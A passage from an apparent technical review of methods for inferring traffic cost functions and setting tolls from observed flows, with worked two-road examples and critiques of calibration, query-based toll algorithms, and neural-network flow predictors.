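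The change of sign matters less than it seems to, because travel time enters this choice twice. It has its own coefficient, and it also makes the available routes less attractive, with a weight of −λ. If the two measures of travel time roughly agree, the total effect of an extra hour is 0.618 − 1 = −0.38 before calibration and −0.305 − 0.037 = −0.34 after it. Commuters therefore avoid slow transport in the uncalibrated model too, where the positive coefficient compensated for a value of λ that was too high.

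This may be why the predictions changed so little:

| Measure on the withheld data | All scales set to 1 | Calibrated scales |
|---|---|---|
| Destination loss | 4.097 | 4.069 |
| Error in transport shares (percentage points) | 4.448 | 4.118 |
| Error in traffic counts (logarithmic) | 1.785 | 1.785 |
| Share of commuters placed on the correct home–work pairs | 0.785 | 0.804 |

The destination loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to a commuter's actual workplace tract. The improvement of 0.028 means this probability rose by about 3%. For comparison, the withheld tracts have an average of 67 possible workplace tracts each, and guessing evenly among 67 gives a loss of 4.2. Even a model with exactly the right shares would have a substantial loss, because it couldn't predict where each individual commuter goes. The task was also easier because the model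 was given the workplace tracts that receive at least five commuters from each home tract.

Hong and Kim chose the scales using the same 225 tracts they used for these results, so the results are not a test on held-out data. The resulting bias is probably small, because there were only three scales to choose and the tracts contain more than 180,000 commuters, but the improvements are also small.

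The traffic counts are a more serious problem. A logarithmic error of 1.785 means that predicted flows are typically too high or too low by a factor of about six, even after removing any factor common to all detectors to allow for the model including only commuters while the detectors count all traffic. Calibration didn't reduce the error.

The calibrated λ is also implausibly low. At 0.037 per hour, adding ten minutes to a route lowers the odds that a driver chooses it by only 0.6%, so drivers in the model choose routes almost without regard to time. The estimate for the Ann Arbor commuters described earlier was 0.39 per minute, over 600 times as high. That estimate came from a small sample, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. With λ so low, changing the BPR parameters would barely change the predicted routes, so the study provides almost no evidence about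 whether 0.15 and 4 are right for Los Angeles.

The data on means of transport may also weaken the estimated response to travel time. The survey gives the share of commuters using each means of transport by home tract, not by trip, so Hong and Kim assigned the same shares to all workplaces, except that they limited walking and cycling to short distances. If 10% of a tract's commuters take the bus, about 10% are assigned to it for each workplace, whether the bus journey is quick or slow. This largely removes from the data any tendency to drive when the bus is slow.

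### Congestion from individual routes

All of these studies need flows for a whole network. In *Network learning via multi-agent inverse transportation problems*, Xu, Nourinejad and colleagues instead infer congestion from the routes of a sample of travellers. They treat ordinary link travel times as known and estimate an extra price on each full link, like the price in the earlier example where road 1 could carry only 7 units.

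In that example the flow was (7, 5) and the travel times were 17 and 18.5. The method starts with a price of zero on road 1 and finds, for each driver, the smallest change in that price that would make the driver's own route the cheapest. The 7 drivers on road 1 need no change, while the 5 on road 2 need a price of 1.5. The average, 0.625, becomes the new starting price. In the next round the drivers on road 2 again need 1.5, and the average rises to 0.99. The average keeps rising towards the correct price of 1.5.

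The price keeps rising until it explains every observed route, so unusual drivers strongly affect it. Suppose a third road takes 30 minutes, and one driver uses it to drop off a parcel. The prices on roads 1 and 2 would have to rise to 13 and 11.5 to explain this trip.

Xu and colleagues first tested the approach without capacity limits, on a simulated network with five links and three routes. The estimated costs explained the choices of all 500 travellers and correctly predicted how they would divide after one link closed. However, the method estimated that link's average cost at 0.009, when the true average was 0.50. Few travellers used the link, and any cost high enough to keep the others off it would have fit the observed choices.

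To test the price estimates, the researchers put capacity limits on two links of a standard 19-link test network. Given 100 sampled routes and which links had limits, the method recovered the true prices of 7 and 5. They then cut the capacity of the second link, which should have raised its price from 5 to 6. The estimate didn't change until a driver took a detour that nobody had used before. They also note that the method can't detect when a link is no longer full, so a price never falls back to zero by itself.

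The final test used the freeways of Queens, New York, on a morning in June 2017. Every five minutes for three hours, Xu and colleagues picked an origin and a destination at random and asked Google Maps for the quickest route. The prices estimated from these 37 routes generally rose through the morning, and the map showed several of the links with positive prices as congested.

Google Maps, not drivers, chose the routes in this test. It calculates the quickest route from current travel times, so the method was inferring the delays behind a computer's route choices. Xu and colleagues say that the accuracy of the prices "cannot be established quantitatively", and they rely on a visual comparison with the map. They could also have compared the prices with the delays in Google's travel times. Even accurate prices would give only the extra cost of a link at one moment. To turn them into a cost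 function, an analyst would also need to know how much traffic the link was carrying at the time.

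## Predicting and steering traffic without recovering the costs

Flow data rarely determine the true cost functions, but some questions about traffic have the same answer under every set of costs that fits. In the two-road example, four pairs of cost functions that produce the same flows at every demand give these predictions at a demand of 12:

| Costs of roads 1 and 2 | Flows | Flows with a toll of 3 on road 1 | Best split | Price of anarchy | Flows if a third road opens that always takes 17 minutes |
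|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + x₁, 16 + 0.5x₂ (true) | (8, 4) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 1.029 | (7, 2, 3) |
| 20 + 2x₁, 32 + x₂ | (8, 4) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | 1.029 | (0, 0, 12) |
| x₁, 6 + 0.5x₂ | (8, 4) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 1.067 | (8, 4, 0) |
| (10 + x₁)², (16 + 0.5x₂)² | (8, 4) | (7.94, 4.06) | (6.23, 5.77) | 1.051 | (0, 0, 12) |

The second pair doubles the true costs and so halves the predicted effect of a toll. It still identifies the best split, because doubling the total cost of every split doesn't change which one is lowest. But an analyst using it would charge a toll of 6 to reach that split, when the correct toll is 3. Real drivers would then split (4, 8), at a total cost of 216 excluding tolls, the same as with no toll.

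The third pair lowers both true costs by 10. It correctly predicts the response to the toll and the 6 units of cost saved by the best routing. Only the ratio of the two totals is wrong, because the total falls from 96 to 90 instead of from 216 to 210. A city deciding whether a toll is worth its running costs needs only the saving, so this error would not affect the decision.

Squaring the costs also changes the best split, so an analyst who reports a best split from flow counts is assuming that the cost functions are straight lines.

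All four pairs give the same predictions for some changes to the roads. For example, if the city widens road 2 so that it carries twice the traffic at the same cost, each pair predicts flows of (8.4, 9.6) at a demand of 18. Their predictions for the new 17-minute road differ completely, because drivers compare its time with the cost of the old roads.

Traffic counts at several demand levels are enough to predict flows at other demand levels, after a closure, or after a known change in capacity, as long as the assumed form of the cost functions holds at the new flows. Predicting the effect of a toll also requires the unit of cost, which a single toll experiment can supply. To predict the effect of a new road or compute the price of anarchy, the analyst needs the level of the costs too, which requires measured travel times.

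### Finding tolls by experiment

Bhaskar and colleagues ask whether an authority can steer traffic without estimating costs. In their query model, the authority knows the network, the demands and its target flow, which might limit traffic near hospitals and schools. In each query, it sets any tolls it likes and observes the resulting equilibrium. The aim is to find tolls that produce the target flow in as few queries as possible.

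With two roads, a binary search is enough to find the right toll. Suppose the target is 6 units on each road, with a total demand of 12, and the right toll on road 1 lies between 0 and 8. A toll of 4 leaves 5.33 units on road 1, which is too few. A toll of 2 leaves 6.67, which is too many, and a toll of 3 leaves exactly 6.

On a larger network, a toll on one link shifts traffic on many others, so the authority can't adjust each toll separately. Bhaskar and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. With straight-line costs, each link has three unknown numbers: its free-flow cost, its slope and the toll it needs. The method starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the true values of all these numbers, and then repeats these steps:

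1. Take the centre of the ellipsoid as a guess at the costs and the tolls.
2. Charge the guessed tolls. If the target flow appears, stop.
3. Check whether the target would be an equilibrium under the guess. If not, some route that the target uses costs more than an alternative, according to the guess. The true costs and the right tolls satisfy the opposite inequality.
4. If the guess passes that check, use the observed flow instead. According to the guess, some route that drivers actually used costs more than an alternative. The true costs, with the tolls just charged, satisfy the opposite inequality.
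5. Discard the part of the ellipsoid that violates the new inequality, enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and return to step 1.

For example, suppose the guess consists of the doubled costs, 20 + 2x₁ and 32 + x₂, and a toll of 6 on road 1. It predicts the target (6, 6), but the observed flow is (4, 8). Drivers are using road 2, so it can't cost more than road 1 with its toll:

a₂ + 8b₂ ≤ a₁ + 4b₁ + 6.

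The doubled costs violate this because 40 is greater than 34, so the method discards them. The true costs satisfy it, with 20 on each side.

The costs x₁ and 6 + 0.5x₂ also satisfy it, and no query can rule them out, because tolls don't reveal the level common to both costs. The method still works because it needs only the tolls, though it can stop with guessed costs that are badly wrong.

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which includes the number of digits in the unknown parameters. If the cost functions are straight lines and the observed equilibria are exact, the method finds tolls that produce the target flow exactly, or shows that none exist. For polynomial cost functions of a fixed degree, it works with approximate equilibria and brings the flow on every link as close to the target as the authority likes. The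 authority can also rule out tolls on certain links or cap each driver's total toll.

Networks made of smaller pieces joined end to end or side by side need fewer queries. In these networks, a binary search on the difference in tolls between parallel pieces takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of links. The search only requires knowing whether each link carries too much or too little traffic, so moderately inaccurate counts would often be good enough.

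No method can do much better in the worst case. Bhaskar and colleagues consider m parallel roads with a demand of m and a target flow of one unit on each. When empty, the roads cost 0, 2, 4 and so on, in an order the authority doesn't know, and congestion adds at most 1. To put traffic on every road, the tolls have to cancel these differences, so finding the right tolls means finding the order. Each query may reveal the position of only one more road, because every road not yet placed stays empty. Any deterministic method therefore needs at least m queries.

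For 76 parallel roads, that means 76 rounds of tolls. If traffic took six weeks to settle after each change, the experiment would last almost nine years. Six weeks is roughly how long the Ann Arbor commuters' beliefs took to adjust halfway. The authority couldn't safely shorten the wait, because an inequality derived from traffic that is still adjusting might rule out the right tolls. Bhaskar and colleagues mention that the queries could be run on a simulator instead, but whoever built the simulator had to put cost functions into it.

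### When the goal is the lowest total cost

The query model assumes that the authority already knows which flow it wants. If it wants the flow with the lowest total travel cost, flows and tolls at a single demand don't determine which flow that is. Suppose the costs were 10 + 0.5x₁ and 10 + x₂ instead of the true ones. At a demand of 12, a toll of τ on road 1 would leave 8 − 2τ/3 units on that road under either pair. But the best split is (6, 6) under the true costs and (8, 4), which needs no toll, under the alternative.

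Barman, Bhaskar and Swamy (2015), in *Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, use two games of this kind to prove that no algorithm can find the best tolls from equilibrium flows alone. They show that an algorithm can find them if each query also returns the total travel cost. Under the true costs, tolls of 0, 3 and 6 give totals of 216, 210 and 216. Under the alternative costs, the same tolls give 168, 174 and 192, so the authority can see that any toll raises the total.

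On a larger network, their algorithm uses the earlier method to produce each flow it tests, then observes the total cost. The total cost is a convex function of the flows, so a search can find the minimum by comparing values, without knowing the slope. The number of queries is again polynomial. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015) independently obtained a similar result in *Watch and Learn*. An authority could estimate the total cost from traffic counts and measured travel times, which is much easier than fitting a cost function to every link.

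Varying the demand would also distinguish the two pairs. At a demand of 18 without tolls, road 1 carries 10 units under the true costs and 12 under the alternative.

Drivers may also differ in how much they would pay to save a minute. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) gives a simple rule for adjusting tolls after each period, using only the total flow on each road. The accumulated loss relative to the best routing and the accumulated traffic above road capacity both grow more slowly than the number of periods, so their averages per period approach zero. The guarantee does not yet cover ordinary congestion, in which travel times depend on flow, a case the paper leaves to future work.

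### Controlling part of the traffic

Instead of charging tolls, an authority might use Stackelberg routing, in which it chooses the routes of some vehicles, such as a delivery fleet, and lets everyone else respond. This is weaker than tolls. In the two-road example at a demand of 12, sending 4 controlled units to road 2 leaves the flows at (8, 4), because the other drivers all take road 1. With 5 controlled units on road 2, the flows become (7, 5). To reach (6, 6), the authority must control all 6 units on road 2, or half the traffic, because road 2 then costs 19 and road 1 costs 16, so nobody would choose road 2 freely.

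The same reasoning applies to any network. If a link lies on no cheapest route at the target flow, controlled traffic must supply all of that link's target flow. Bhaskar and colleagues use this to find the right routing on networks built by joining pieces end to end or side by side, in at most as many queries as there are links. Their algorithm starts with no controlled traffic and looks for two parallel pieces, one with too much traffic and the other with too little. It then fills the piece with too little with controlled traffic and queries again. In the example, the first query returns (8, 4), so the algorithm fills road 2 with 6 controlled units, and the second query returns (6, 6). The resulting routing always uses as little controlled traffic as possible.

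On other networks, the authority might try to learn an equivalent set of costs, one that predicts the same response to every controlled routing as the true costs. This can take exponentially many queries, even if the predictions need only be approximately right. The proof by Bhaskar and colleagues uses the Braess network whose middle link carries traffic only between two levels of demand. The authority can vary the demand on the rest of the network by sending controlled traffic along a separate link. But the range in which the middle link carries traffic may be only about √d wide and could lie almost anywhere below the total demand d, so the authority may need about √d trials to find it. For a demand of a million, that is about a thousand trials, and every two digits added to the demand multiply the number of trials by ten.

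These problems are hard even when the costs are known. It is NP-hard to decide whether two fully specified sets of straight-line cost functions are equivalent in this sense. It is also NP-hard to find the controlled routing that minimises the average delay of the remaining drivers, or even to approximate that minimum within any factor below 4/3.

These results rule out the strategy of learning equivalent costs first and planning the routing afterwards, but they don't show that steering itself is hard. With tolls, the authority can reach a target even though it can't learn the costs. When Bhaskar and colleagues published, it was an open question whether something similar holds for controlled traffic on general networks.

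### What one link reveals about the whole network

For some purposes, an analyst only needs to know how the cost of a trip rises with demand. Frank (1992), in *Obtaining Network Cost(s) from One Link's Output*, showed how to derive this curve from observations at a single link. The analyst records how the link's flow responds when its own cost changes or when demand changes. The method requires the unknown link costs to be linear in the flows, so the curve consists of connected straight segments. Frank's algorithm computes all the segments from any one of them.

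The method builds on a relation that Frank had studied in *The Equilibrium Worth of a Network Link* (1989). For the two roads, it follows from the potential. Let V(d, τ) be the lowest value of Φ(x) + τx₁ at demand d, where τ is a charge on road 1. The derivative of V with respect to τ is the flow on road 1, and the derivative with respect to d is the trip cost π, including the charge. Since the order of differentiation doesn't matter,

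∂π/∂τ = ∂x₁/∂d.

When both roads are in use, a third of any extra demand takes road 1, so a toll on road 1 must raise everyone's trip cost by a third of the toll. For example, a toll of 3 raises the trip cost from 18 to 19. The analyst could have predicted this increase from counts on road 1 alone.

The same relation connects neighbouring segments. Suppose the analyst knows from travel times that the trip cost π is 10 + d below a demand of 6. A charge of τ raises it to 10 + d + τ. The counter on road 1 shows that drivers start using road 2 when d + τ = 6, so π is 16 at every such point. The counter also shows that beyond these points, π rises by 1/3 for each unit of charge. Moving from one of these points to another raises d by as much as it lowers τ and leaves π at 16, so π must also rise by 1/3 for each unit of demand. With no charge, the curve is therefore 14 + d/3 above a demand of 6,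 which gives the correct costs of 18, 20 and 22 at the three demands in the running example.

The analyst does not observe road 2 but still needs outside information, supplied through the first segment, to set the unit and level of the costs. The choice of link also matters, because a counter on the approach road would again record only the demand. The curve gives the total cost at equilibrium, which is 216 at a demand of 12, but not the total cost under the best routing, which is 210.

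In *Computer generation of network cost from one link's equilibrium data*, Frank and Mladineo (1993) implemented the algorithm and ran it on two test networks. The algorithm's reliance on linear costs is hard to avoid. According to *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (2018), a complicated system of differential equations describes how equilibrium flows change with demand for general costs, even when the costs are known and the links are parallel. That paper therefore approximates the cost functions with piecewise linear functions.

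### Learning the map from demand to flow

An analyst can also fit the flows directly to demand, without estimating costs. The three observations in the running example give x₁ = 4 + d/3. If the data include tolls τ on road 1, a regression gives x₁ = 4 + d/3 − 2τ/3. The analyst can solve this equation for the toll that produces any target flow, as long as the target keeps both roads in use.

Such a fit can fail badly outside the range of the data. At a demand of 3, the line puts 5 units on road 1 and −2 on road 2. Straight-line cost functions fitted to the same three observations correctly predict that all 3 units take road 1, because the prediction also applies the rule that drivers use only the lowest-cost roads.

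Cardoso, Venturato and Walpen (2025), in *Learning from user's behaviour of some well-known congested traffic networks*, trained neural networks to predict equilibrium flows from demand. They drew random demands for several test networks, computed the equilibria from known BPR-type costs, and measured the largest error on any link as a share of the largest link flow. On Sioux Falls, the average error of their basic neural network was 5% for demands in the training range and 15% when they widened the range. On a Chicago network with 2,176 links, the average error rose from 11% to 57%.

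A correction step that pushes the predicted flows towards equilibrium reduced the last figure to 24%, but made the Sioux Falls predictions worse. This step uses the cost functions, as does a second model that learns by minimising the potential and so needs no example flows. Once the training data existed, only the uncorrected neural networks and some simple regressions worked without the cost functions. The regressions often came closest to the true link flows, but on most of the networks their predictions didn't satisfy the demand.

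Predicting flows is harder when the network changes. After the city widens road 2, the fitted line still predicts 10 units on road 1 at a demand of 18, but the new equilibrium has 8.4. The old demands and flows don't show how the line should change. *DiLLSUE* (2026), which presents a fast solver for logit equilibria, raises this objection to one trained model. That model learned from at least 1,200 solved examples, all of which would have to be solved again if the network changed. It also doesn't measure how far its predictions are from equilibrium, whereas the solver reports this gap for every solution.

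One response is to train on many altered networks. In *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks*, Agriesti, Cantelmo and Pereira (2026) made 336 versions of a network of eastern Massachusetts, each with 5% to 30% of the links removed, and computed equilibria for 74 demand patterns on each version. They trained a model to adapt to a new set of closures from a few examples. On three sets of closures it had not seen, the model explained 84% to 91% of the variation in link flows, although it put traffic on some closed links.

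This is a good result for such severe disruptions, but the model still needed a few equilibria from each altered network. In a real flood, the analyst would have to wait for traffic to settle or compute them from cost functions. The training set would also be hard to collect from real traffic, because a city would have to close its roads in 336 different ways.

In *From Optimization to Prediction*, Ameli, Shams and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on equilibria of the full Sioux Falls network. They then tested it with two or three links closed at random, without training it on new examples. The average error in route flows was 3.6% with two closures and 4.3% with three. But closing so few links leaves most routes open, so a low average doesn't show how well the model predicts the diverted traffic. Ameli and colleagues acknowledge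 that the model uses a fixed list of routes and isn't designed for closures that make the list unusable.

Another response is to learn something that stays the same when the network changes. Waugh and colleagues estimated drivers' utilities from their behaviour in one artificial routing game and used the estimates to predict behaviour in four altered games, including one with a new highway and one with an extra driver. One of their baselines, a record of how often drivers chose each combination of routes, can't predict the use of a highway that didn't exist when the choices were recorded.

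*WardropNet* (Jungel, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. A neural network outputs the parameters of the cost functions, a final layer computes the resulting equilibrium, and training adjusts the parameters until the predicted flows match the data. The method predicted flows significantly better than purely statistical models. If a road closed, an analyst could in principle remove its link and recompute the equilibrium without retraining. But the learned costs could have the wrong unit or level, so a model that fits every count could still predict that all the traffic, or none of it, would take a new 17-minute road.
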